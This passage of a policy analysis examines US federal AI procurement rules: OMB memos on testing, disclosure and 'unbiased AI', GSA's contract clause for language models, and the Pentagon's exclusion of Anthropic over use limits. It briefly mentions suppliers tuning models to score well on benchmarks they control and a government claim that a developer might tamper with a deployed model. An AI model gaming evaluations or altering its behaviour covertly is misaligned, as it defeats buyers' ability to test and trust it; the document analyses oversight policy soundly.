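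Agencies must also guard against lock-in, where leaving a supplier would cost so much that the customer stays. A contract might require the supplier to pass on the knowledge needed to run the system, provide data and models in a form a successor can use, and give the agency rights to code produced under the contract. OMB suggests agencies could favour bidders that neither impose minimum spending nor offer discounts for exclusivity. These terms are meant to save money, but they would also help an agency enforce any other condition, because its threat to leave is more believable when leaving costs little. This raises q, the chance of enforcement in the earlier formula.

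Each contract must let the agency evaluate the system's performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own test data, which the supplier should not be able to see. The agency may let the supplier run the tests, but must monitor them closely and, if practicable, get enough detail to verify or repeat the results. OMB encourages agencies to require suppliers to meet a performance standard before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short.

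Under the 2024 memo, contracts could not stop agencies from disclosing test results. M-25-22 narrowed this protection to disclosing them "internally", so a supplier could negotiate a term that keeps a federal agency's findings from a city or hospital that uses the same model.

OMB also wants agencies to buy as much American-made AI as the law allows, but it sets no quota. The rules apply to solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals after that date. Agencies had until December 29, 2025, to update their purchasing procedures, and GSA had 200 days to build a shared library of contract clauses and negotiated prices for the executive branch.

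### High-impact uses

A companion memo, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. It affects suppliers mainly through its rules for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, health, safety or access to services, or something of public importance such as critical infrastructure. Diagnosing patients, forecasting crime and deciding who receives benefits usually count as high-impact.

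Before an agency puts AI to such a use, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment that includes a summary of the data used to design, train and test it. If the agency bought the system, it will need much of this information from the supplier, and M-25-22 directs it to request enough to finish the assessment. The supplier does not have to give the agency access to the model itself. Without that access, the agency can test the system by querying it and studying the answers, or by sending the supplier test data and getting the results back.

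OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes work with hazardous chemicals and biological agents. The rule covers an agency's own use of AI for that work and does not require the agency to assess whether the same model could help someone outside the agency make a weapon.

Agencies have considerable freedom in applying these rules. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and small pilots are exempt. Hiring is on the list of presumed high-impact uses, but the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The definition allows this reading because AI that only contributes to a decision may not be a principal basis for it.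 An agency that adopts this reading requires less disclosure from its supplier.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes M-25-21 as more flexible and agency-driven than the memo it replaced. The group had already found that agencies and suppliers could struggle to fit AI guidance into ordinary procurement rules, particularly when deciding when to assess risks during a purchase.

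### The Unbiased AI Principles

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Agencies received their instructions for carrying it out on December 11, in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04. The order sets two principles:

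- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

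OMB did not set a minimum accuracy rate or a pass mark for neutrality. Agencies judge compliance from information that the supplier provides, and every solicitation for an LLM must request at least four items:

- The acceptable use policy.
- A model card, or a similar summary of the whole system or its data. OMB observes that these often cover the training process, known risks, steps to reduce them, and test scores.
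- Tutorials, developer guides or other help for users.
- A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A general email inbox is enough.

A developer that sells to businesses will probably have most of these documents already. Its cost of complying, C in the earlier formula, is then close to zero, and it would hand over the documents even if it thought enforcement was unlikely.

An agency can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, as a public-facing chatbot might. It could request the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything), a description of what the content filters block, and the results of bias tests. One such test compares a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics, such as requests to argue each side of a dispute. The list also includes red-teaming, but only as a way to find biased output. Suppliers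 may also have to disclose changes they made to comply with foreign regulations, so a safety measure that a developer adopted for European law could be reviewed as a possible source of bias.

OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring suppliers to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This is sensible, because every extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. However, OMB does not tell agencies to ask how well the developer protects the copies it already has.

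The requirements are harder to apply when an agency buys through a reseller. Agencies must request information about an LLM even when it is part of another company's product. But OMB concedes that what a reseller can provide depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, and it tells agencies to allow for this. M-26-04 does not require resellers to pass its obligations down to developers, so a developer can weaken the requirement by not answering the reseller's questions.

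Agencies had to include the principles in new solicitations immediately. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures and give their own staff a way to report violations. They should make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a supplier refuses to fix a violation. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", but should do so before extending any of them.

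The memo does not apply to national security systems or to models under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should still check those models before use. It expires after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance "relatively limited" and notes that it does not bar agencies from buying any particular model.

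### How many conditions protect outsiders

The requirements in the three current memos sort into the four kinds of condition as follows.

| Kind of condition | What agencies ask of suppliers |
|---|---|
| Data protection and security | No training on nonpublic agency data without consent; limits on what the supplier keeps; privacy terms |
| Reliability | Access for regular testing; performance standards for new versions (encouraged); truthful answers; model card, user guides and feedback channel |
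| Fair treatment of people affected by the agency's use | Information for impact assessments of high-impact uses; ideological neutrality |
| Developer safety practices | None |

The terms on lock-in, intellectual property and American-made AI fit none of the four. They protect the agency's budget or domestic industry.

The model card comes closest to a developer safety practice, since it may describe a model's risks and what the developer did about them. But a developer that never tested for dangerous abilities could still submit one. The 2024 memo required two such practices, reporting incidents and sharing red-team results, but OMB dropped both requirements.

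The neutrality condition only partly fits its row. Slanted answers could harm people who deal with an agency, but the condition is also an attempt to influence how developers build their models. The White House is evidently willing to use federal purchasing this way against political bias, but it has left tests for weapons risks to the developers.

A developer could also limit much of its response to government customers, for example by giving agencies a version with a different system prompt and leaving its public chatbot unchanged.

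### Suppliers that grade themselves

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supports the aim of unbiased AI but thinks OMB did too little to secure it. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she objects that suppliers evaluate themselves. They choose what to put in their model cards, and they can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks that the industry often designed. She notes that xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Because OMB specified so little about what a model card must contain, an agency could still accept this one.

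Hickok also criticises M-26-04 for not requiring independent evaluation. The gap in the written rules is smaller than she suggests, because M-25-22 still applies and gives agencies the right to test what they buy. But she has a point in practice, since the government has acknowledged that USAi, its shared platform for trying models from several companies, has no guardrails beyond those the developers supply.

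She is also right that the feedback channel leads to the supplier, which has an interest in playing down complaints. Agencies must also set up their own reporting process, but neither they nor suppliers have to publish what users report. Outsiders have few other sources of information. Civilian agencies had reported 2,133 uses of AI at the beginning of 2025, Hickok writes, but the public generally cannot see the purchase terms or the risks that agencies identified.

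Hickok's most serious complaint is about existing contracts. Most of the large developers already had federal contracts when OMB issued the memo, and its phrase "to the extent practicable" lets an agency leave those contracts unchanged for now. xAI's 18-month agreement, signed in September 2025, could run until March 2027 without the new terms. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok writes that by March 2026 the administration had not imposed any on xAI, even though her group and others had sent OMB examples of biased answers from Grok.

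Supporters of lighter terms argue that they keep suppliers in the market and let agencies adopt AI sooner. When the White House (2025) announced the two April memos, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. OMB also wants to attract companies that have never sold to the government, and long questionnaires would burden them most. Companies have objected even to the present terms. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected when GSA put the principles into a draft contract clause.

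But companies often object to terms that they go on to accept. The carmakers refused to bid in 1968 after facing requirements that cost real money, whereas M-26-04 mostly requires paperwork that developers have already produced. The memo is therefore a poor test of whether suppliers would leave over something more demanding, such as an independent audit. Hickok answers the worry about burden with her interviews of more than 20 public procurement professionals, all of whom wanted independent evaluations and disclosure of risks before purchase. Their support is more persuasive because they would do some of the extra work themselves, but they would not decide whether companies bid.

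### What agencies have done since the deadline

Two departments' responses show how much agencies can strengthen or loosen the instructions. The Department of Energy's letter to its contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), is dated May 8, about two months after the deadline. It includes a ready-made clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase.

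The clause is stricter than OMB's minimum. The supplier must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, check every year that the system still complies, and give notice before making material changes that could affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of its outputs. If the department finds a serious violation, it can demand a plan to correct it. If the supplier does not fix the violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the supplier's performance history or end the contract. The supplier must pay for corrections and extra testing.

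The Department of Energy also requires the main contractor to pass the clause on to subcontractors at every tier, which fills the gap that OMB left for resellers. The department can also ask what red-teaming took place before release, without OMB's focus on bias. An official could use this to find out whether a developer had tested if its model would help someone make biological weapons. The developer would have to describe any tests it ran, but it would not have to run any.

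The supplier still does the bias testing, and the department sees a summary if it asks for one. The clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes the tests. The department also excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories, because it had not worked out how to apply the policy to research.

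*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued its templates on October 20, 2026, seven months after the deadline. The templates help officials choose which disclosures to request, and they supply wording for solicitations and contracts. Each branch of the military can adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. The covering memo describes compliance with M-26-04 as mandatory, and OMB does not appear to have replaced M-26-04.

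Agencies have begun to write the principles into their purchasing rules, but there is no public sign that any agency has rejected a model or ended a contract over a violation, or that any developer has retrained a model to comply. M-26-04 was due to expire less than fourteen months after the Pentagon's templates came out.

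## The General Services Administration's contract clause for language models

GSA spent much of 2026 turning OMB's AI memos, which instruct agencies, into contract terms that bind suppliers. Its standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, takes its number from the GSA Acquisition Regulation, the agency's own purchasing rules. Other agencies order from contracts that GSA negotiates, so one GSA clause can cover much more of a developer's revenue than a single department's clause could.

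GSA published a draft of the clause in March, a revision in June and the final text at the end of September. The March draft would have stopped suppliers from enforcing many of their own safety rules against the government, which shows that a buyer can use its money to loosen a developer's safety practices as well as to tighten them.

### The March draft

GSA released the first draft of the clause on March 6 as part of a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA bypassed the traditional rulemaking process and gave suppliers only two weeks to comment. After companies asked for more time, GSA extended the comment deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of that update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*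 (2026).

GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. This is an any-lawful-use term, which lets a customer use a model for any lawful purpose even if the developer's acceptable use policy forbids it. The draft also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause prevailed over any conflicting supplier terms. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in a dispute over a similar any-lawful-use term.

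Suppose a developer's policy forbids using its model to track people's movements, but an agency has legal authority to track someone. Under the March draft, the agency could have used the model to do so, and the developer could not have configured it to refuse. One argument for such a rule is that elected lawmakers decide what agencies may do, and a supplier can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. But the rule would also have removed a safeguard for people outside the contract where the law is permissive or out of date.

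GSA softened the rule in two ways. First, it did not require suppliers to retrain a model or change its weights. A developer would presumably have had to remove filters and instructions it had placed around the model, but could have kept the refusals the model learned in training. Second, GSA let an agency and its supplier revise the licence terms for an individual order, so a developer could have kept its restrictions, but only by persuading each agency separately.

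The draft clause covered AI that contractors used in their own work as well as AI they supplied to the government (Robbins, Cooper et al., 2026, *AI for GSA Contractors*). It could have applied to a consultancy whose staff drafted a report with a chatbot. The draft allowed contractors to use only American AI with no foreign-developed components, and made them responsible for the compliance of every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI.

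Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for its AI provider's compliance with every provision, even though its only agreement with that provider was a set of non-negotiable click-through terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a trade association of federal suppliers, warned in its comments on the draft that excessive burdens could drive companies out of the market and leave the government "less, not more, secure".

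### The June revision

GSA published a heavily revised draft on June 17 and invited comments until August 3. The draft removed the any-lawful-use licence and the ban on refusals. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the new licence covered only the purposes and work set out in the contract, and only commercially available features. If a developer's ordinary product declines certain requests, an agency buying it on these terms would have a weak claim to a version that answers them.

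Suppliers won several other changes. GSA replaced the ban on foreign AI with a requirement to use American models as much as possible, and it allowed incidental foreign components that posed no risk of foreign control. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also lists protection for trade secrets, a cap on some costs, and a chance to fix violations before termination.

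The June draft applied only when an LLM processed government data, and it exempted LLMs inside common products such as word processors. But it covered all contracts that GSA administers, not just those in the catalogue. It might still have covered a contractor that put government data into an outside chatbot while preparing its work.

GSA made the political-neutrality terms stricter by requiring contractors to "ensure" that a model followed the Unbiased AI Principles, where the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues saw a particular risk for contractors whose AI providers build in content moderation or safety policies. Even without a general ban on refusals, an official who thought a refusal was politically slanted could have challenged it as a breach of neutrality. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to keep a record of the times a model declined a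 query relevant to government work.

GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Palantir, a data-analysis company that builds other developers' models into its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that GSA lacked the authority to make a governmentwide rule and that a platform company should not be responsible for how another company's model behaves, Will reports. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open models, objected that the publisher of a freely downloadable model could not meet data-protection duties for data it never received. Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models. All three were among the more than 230 companies that had signed a July letter urging the government to protect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

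Megan Petersen of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said at a GSA listening session that the definition of government data was still too broad, according to Washington Technology's *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, and three other organisations named the Unbiased AI Principles as a key concern in a joint letter.

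Some companies also warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts. This threat is more credible than one to stop selling to the government altogether, because a supplier that dislikes GSA's terms can steer its customers towards one of the other purchasing routes.

### The final clause

GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, an approved departure from the written regulation for a whole category of contracts. GSA (2026) instructs its purchasing staff to follow its deviations instead of the regulation. The clause became mandatory on October 19, 2026, though officials could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

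The table shows how the main terms changed.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | AI that contractors supply to the government or use in their work | An LLM processes government data, with exceptions | The government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Who else must comply | Every AI provider behind the contractor | Companies in four roles, including developers | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
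| Neutrality and accuracy | Commercial efforts to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | A duty to ensure that the model follows them | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Contractor reports its own violations | No | Any known violation, within 72 hours | Material violations, within 72 hours |
| Suspension of the AI | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
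| Liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | The contracting officer sets a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers products such as chatbots, AI agents and LLM-enabled document and productivity tools. The clause does not apply if only the contractor's internal systems use an LLM. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had asked GSA to exempt AI features in all commercial products, so suppliers lost when the clause expressly included productivity tools.

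The clause takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking a button. GSA removed the any-lawful-use licence and the ban on refusals in June, and Will's account of the later changes gives no indication that either returned. Precedence alone restricts developers much less than those terms would have. The clause overrides a developer's acceptable use policy only where the two conflict, and because the clause is mainly about data, most usage restrictions have little in it to conflict with. A dispute could still arise if a contract named a purpose that the developer's policy forbids, but the developer could have objected before signing.

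Most of the clause concerns data. Both drafts gave the government ownership of its prompts and the resulting outputs, and barred suppliers from using them to train or improve AI models or to guide their marketing. Suppliers had to keep government data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. In the final text, GSA excluded some technical system information and the supplier's own material from the data it claims. Hosting, support and security companies may access government data only as far as the contract requires.

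GSA also defined "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used an LLM and that reveal how the government works or what it is privately doing. A log showing that a diplomatic office had suddenly asked hundreds of questions about one country might qualify, even without the text of the questions. The definition resembles a test that Tillipman, the procurement lawyer quoted earlier, proposed at the July listening session.

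Tillipman said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the language on the Unbiased AI Principles, and thought the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Contractors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request, and the government can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, did not object to testing for bias but said she did not know what that phrase meant. She worried that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose models produced content they disliked. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought some terms could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

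### Which developers the clause reaches

*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that the June draft covered the whole supply chain, including developers that might have no contract with the government. A contractor could either include the requirements in its own agreement with the developer or get a signed attestation that the developer had met them.

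*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, argues that neither method would work. According to the coalition, major LLM providers sell on standard, non-negotiable terms and do not sign separate attestations for each customer's contracts. The claim is plausible, and OMB had already conceded a similar point about resellers, though the coalition has reason to stress the difficulty because its members would benefit from lighter obligations.

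The coalition proposed that GSA negotiate terms with the leading developers and publish a list of accepted companies. This would be a great improvement for any condition on a developer's safety practices, because the government would bargain once with each of a handful of companies instead of relying on hundreds of contractors with much less bargaining power. The final clause still relies on contractors, who must make their "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors. They can show compliance through contract terms, attestations and records of their own checks. A contractor that asked a developer for information and got no answer could perhaps meet this requirement by documenting the attempt.

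GSA accepted Nvidia's argument that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Under the final text, a contractor must pass the requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. If an agency buys directly from a developer, the developer is the contractor and the clause binds it. If a software company sends an agency's prompts to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data, so the software company must pass the clause on to it. But if a cloud company runs the model on its own servers, the developer may never handle the data, and the clause may not bind the developer.

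Nvidia's principle makes sense for protecting data, since a company cannot lose or misuse data it never has. It is a poor principle for developer safety practices, because the company that trained a model decides how to test it for dangerous abilities and when to release it, regardless of who runs the servers.

GSA made a further exception for fully open models, those released with their code and training data as well as their weights. Contractors need not pass on the rules about foreign control to the makers of these models. The exception does not cover makers who release only the weights.

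### Notice of weaker guardrails

One term in the clause comes close to a condition on developer safety practices. It requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same duty applies to changes that increase bias or make the model less truthful or less capable.

Both drafts required the notice to describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor or the developer had evaluated the change, and any new limitations, trade-offs or possible harms. If a developer relaxed its limits on questions about viruses, for example, the government could learn from the account of the evaluation whether anyone had checked that the new version did not help people make biological weapons.

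However, the duty to report depends on a change in the guardrails, not on how dangerous the model is. A developer whose model never had any guardrails has nothing to report. Nor would a developer have to report weakened guardrails if it released a model much better at biology with the same guardrails as before, although the new model might make those guardrails inadequate. (The June draft separately required 30 days' notice before a contractor replaced or materially changed a model, but only as a planned change to the service.)

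The June draft also started the seven-day period when the contractor identified the change. A company that tests new versions carefully will identify more problems than one that barely tests them, so it will have more to report. Many contractors will not know about a change. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that contractors often learn of changes to a model only if the developer publishes release notes.

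Even a prompt and honest notice may not lead to any action. In June GSA addressed the notice to the contracting officer, who manages the purchase. An officer who bought a document tool for a benefits agency would want to know if the tool had become less accurate, but has little reason to investigate whether it has become more likely to discuss viruses and probably lacks the expertise to do so.

The government has a separate process for finding security risks in models. Will reported in August that White House officials planned to review closed models but not open ones. A contracting officer could send a worrying notice to those reviewers, but GSA does not appear to require this.

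The clause also requires incident reports, but only for cybersecurity incidents affecting government data. A model that gave a member of the public instructions for a weapon would not trigger a report. The coalition asked GSA to define AI-specific incidents separately, mainly to spare its members duplicate reports. Such a definition could have allowed the reporting requirement to extend to dangerous behaviour by models.

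### The right to test and suspend

The government has a stronger right to run its own tests than to receive notices. It may run automated assessments of a model's safety, bias and truthfulness. Under the June draft, officials had to disclose their test questions only if they used a finding of bias to penalise the contractor. As with the hidden test data under M-25-22, this secrecy keeps a supplier from tuning its model to pass. Officials also don't have to trust an attestation about something they can test themselves.

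GSA did not define "safety", so an agency could test whether a model helps with biological weapons or only whether it is rude to the public. The clause permits these tests but does not require them. Automated questions also show only how a model responds, not how well its developer guards the weights or whether the developer would delay a dangerous release. The March draft specified that officials would test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which could differ from the version the developer sells to everyone else.

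The government also has some help in testing replacement models. The March draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version, and 15 days with a minor one, before withdrawing the old one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies renewing their contracts adopt the final clause's combination of change notices, access to successor models and buyer-run tests. If many companies did so, more customers would test new models before switching, mainly to check that their own work still ran properly.

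If an agency dislikes what it finds, it can suspend the model at any time, which is less drastic than termination. Both drafts tied suspension to performance problems. GSA dropped that wording, so an agency probably doesn't have to show that the product performed badly.

An agency that ends a contract for cause can also recover some of the cost of removing the system (its decommissioning costs). The cap would be $250,000 on a $1 million order. In both drafts, however, suppliers owed these costs only if the agency ended the contract over the Unbiased AI Principles. A supplier that had only weakened its guardrails could lose the contract but would not have owed decommissioning costs.

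The sums at stake could justify some spending on safety work. With the illustrative 50% margin and one-in-four chance of enforcement used earlier, $5 million of orders would justify spending up to $625,000 a year. That is slightly more than the highest fee *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for a limited audit. GSA could probably get a developer that sold widely to the government to undergo such an audit, but its clause does not require one.

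Officials could also use the powers to test and suspend to push developers toward fewer refusals, which GSA wanted in March. They could threaten to suspend a model they thought refused too much, and officials worried about weapons could use the same threat to get more refusals. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Will that the final text gives officials less opportunity for political abuse than the drafts did, but still leaves some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

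## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic over use restrictions

GSA dropped its any-lawful-use term after suppliers objected. The Pentagon insisted on a similar term, which required fewer safety restrictions, and in March 2026 it excluded Anthropic from military work for refusing the term.

### The agreement and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had also granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

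The military used a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, under a looser usage policy than the public one. The policy allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision). These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

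Both limits count as developer safety practices because they protect Americans whose records an agency might collect and anyone a weapon might attack by mistake. They also required unusually little of Anthropic, which did not have to run tests or delay releases to keep them. Its only real loss was the business of customers who objected.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services, which meant Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

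Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Their emails stayed polite while press coverage of the dispute grew. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them.

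Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

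Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump used Truth Social to order every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

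The formal notice, dated March 3, reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and written, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two posts

Hegseth made the designation under two laws. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. The exclusion must address the risk that an "adversary" will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The secretary must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. The law gives him no power over other agencies, or over contractors' business outside these systems.

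The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (section 4713 of Title 41), defines the risk more broadly. It includes acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under this law by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to litigate the same dispute in two courts.

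| Measure | Whom it bound | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Every federal agency | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post, ban on commercial activity | Every company that does business with the military, in all its dealings with Anthropic | Lin blocked it; the government conceded that no law authorised it |
| Designation under section 3252 | The department and its contractors, for national security systems | Lin set it aside |
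| Designation under the 2018 law | The department and its contractors, for the department's information systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

### The ruling against the wider ban

Lin suspended the first three measures on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it notice and a hearing. She also found that the designation before her went beyond what section 3252 allows.

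Lin's finding of retaliation relies heavily on officials' own words. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Hegseth's post had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and its ideology. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

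The memo was also wrong about the technology. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, but a copy of Claude on the military's systems does not change, and Anthropic cannot reach it. An upgrade means replacing the whole model, and the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. The government did not dispute this in court, but argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lin replied that many IT suppliers could do the same with their updates, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

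The government also did not act as though it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the military, and Michael kept negotiating after calling the company hostile. From April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the company was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

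Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the restriction on Anthropic's private deals with no federal connection is gone, but the department may still act on an ordinary preference for another supplier.

### The ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article about the opinion on the news site Bot Mutiny, describes the reasoning of Judge Gregory Katsas, whom Judge Neomi Rao joined.

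Katsas gave the words of the 2018 law their dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" a product is to arrange or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function is to decline to allow it. On his reading, Anthropic does both when it shapes Claude through training and restricts its use. He accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble but considered them irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

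He was also not persuaded by a point to which Lin had given great weight, that Anthropic cannot change a model once the military has it. He wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and Anthropic trains every one.

On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19, responded to them, and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

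Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". The word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

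Henderson identifies a real problem with the majority's reading. Software licences routinely restrict what customers may do, so a great many suppliers "manipulate" their products in Katsas's sense. Their main protection is the secretary's judgement about which restrictions endanger national security, and the majority was very reluctant to second-guess that judgement.

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which requires an adversary, but the two rulings disagree about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was reacting to what Anthropic refused to sign.

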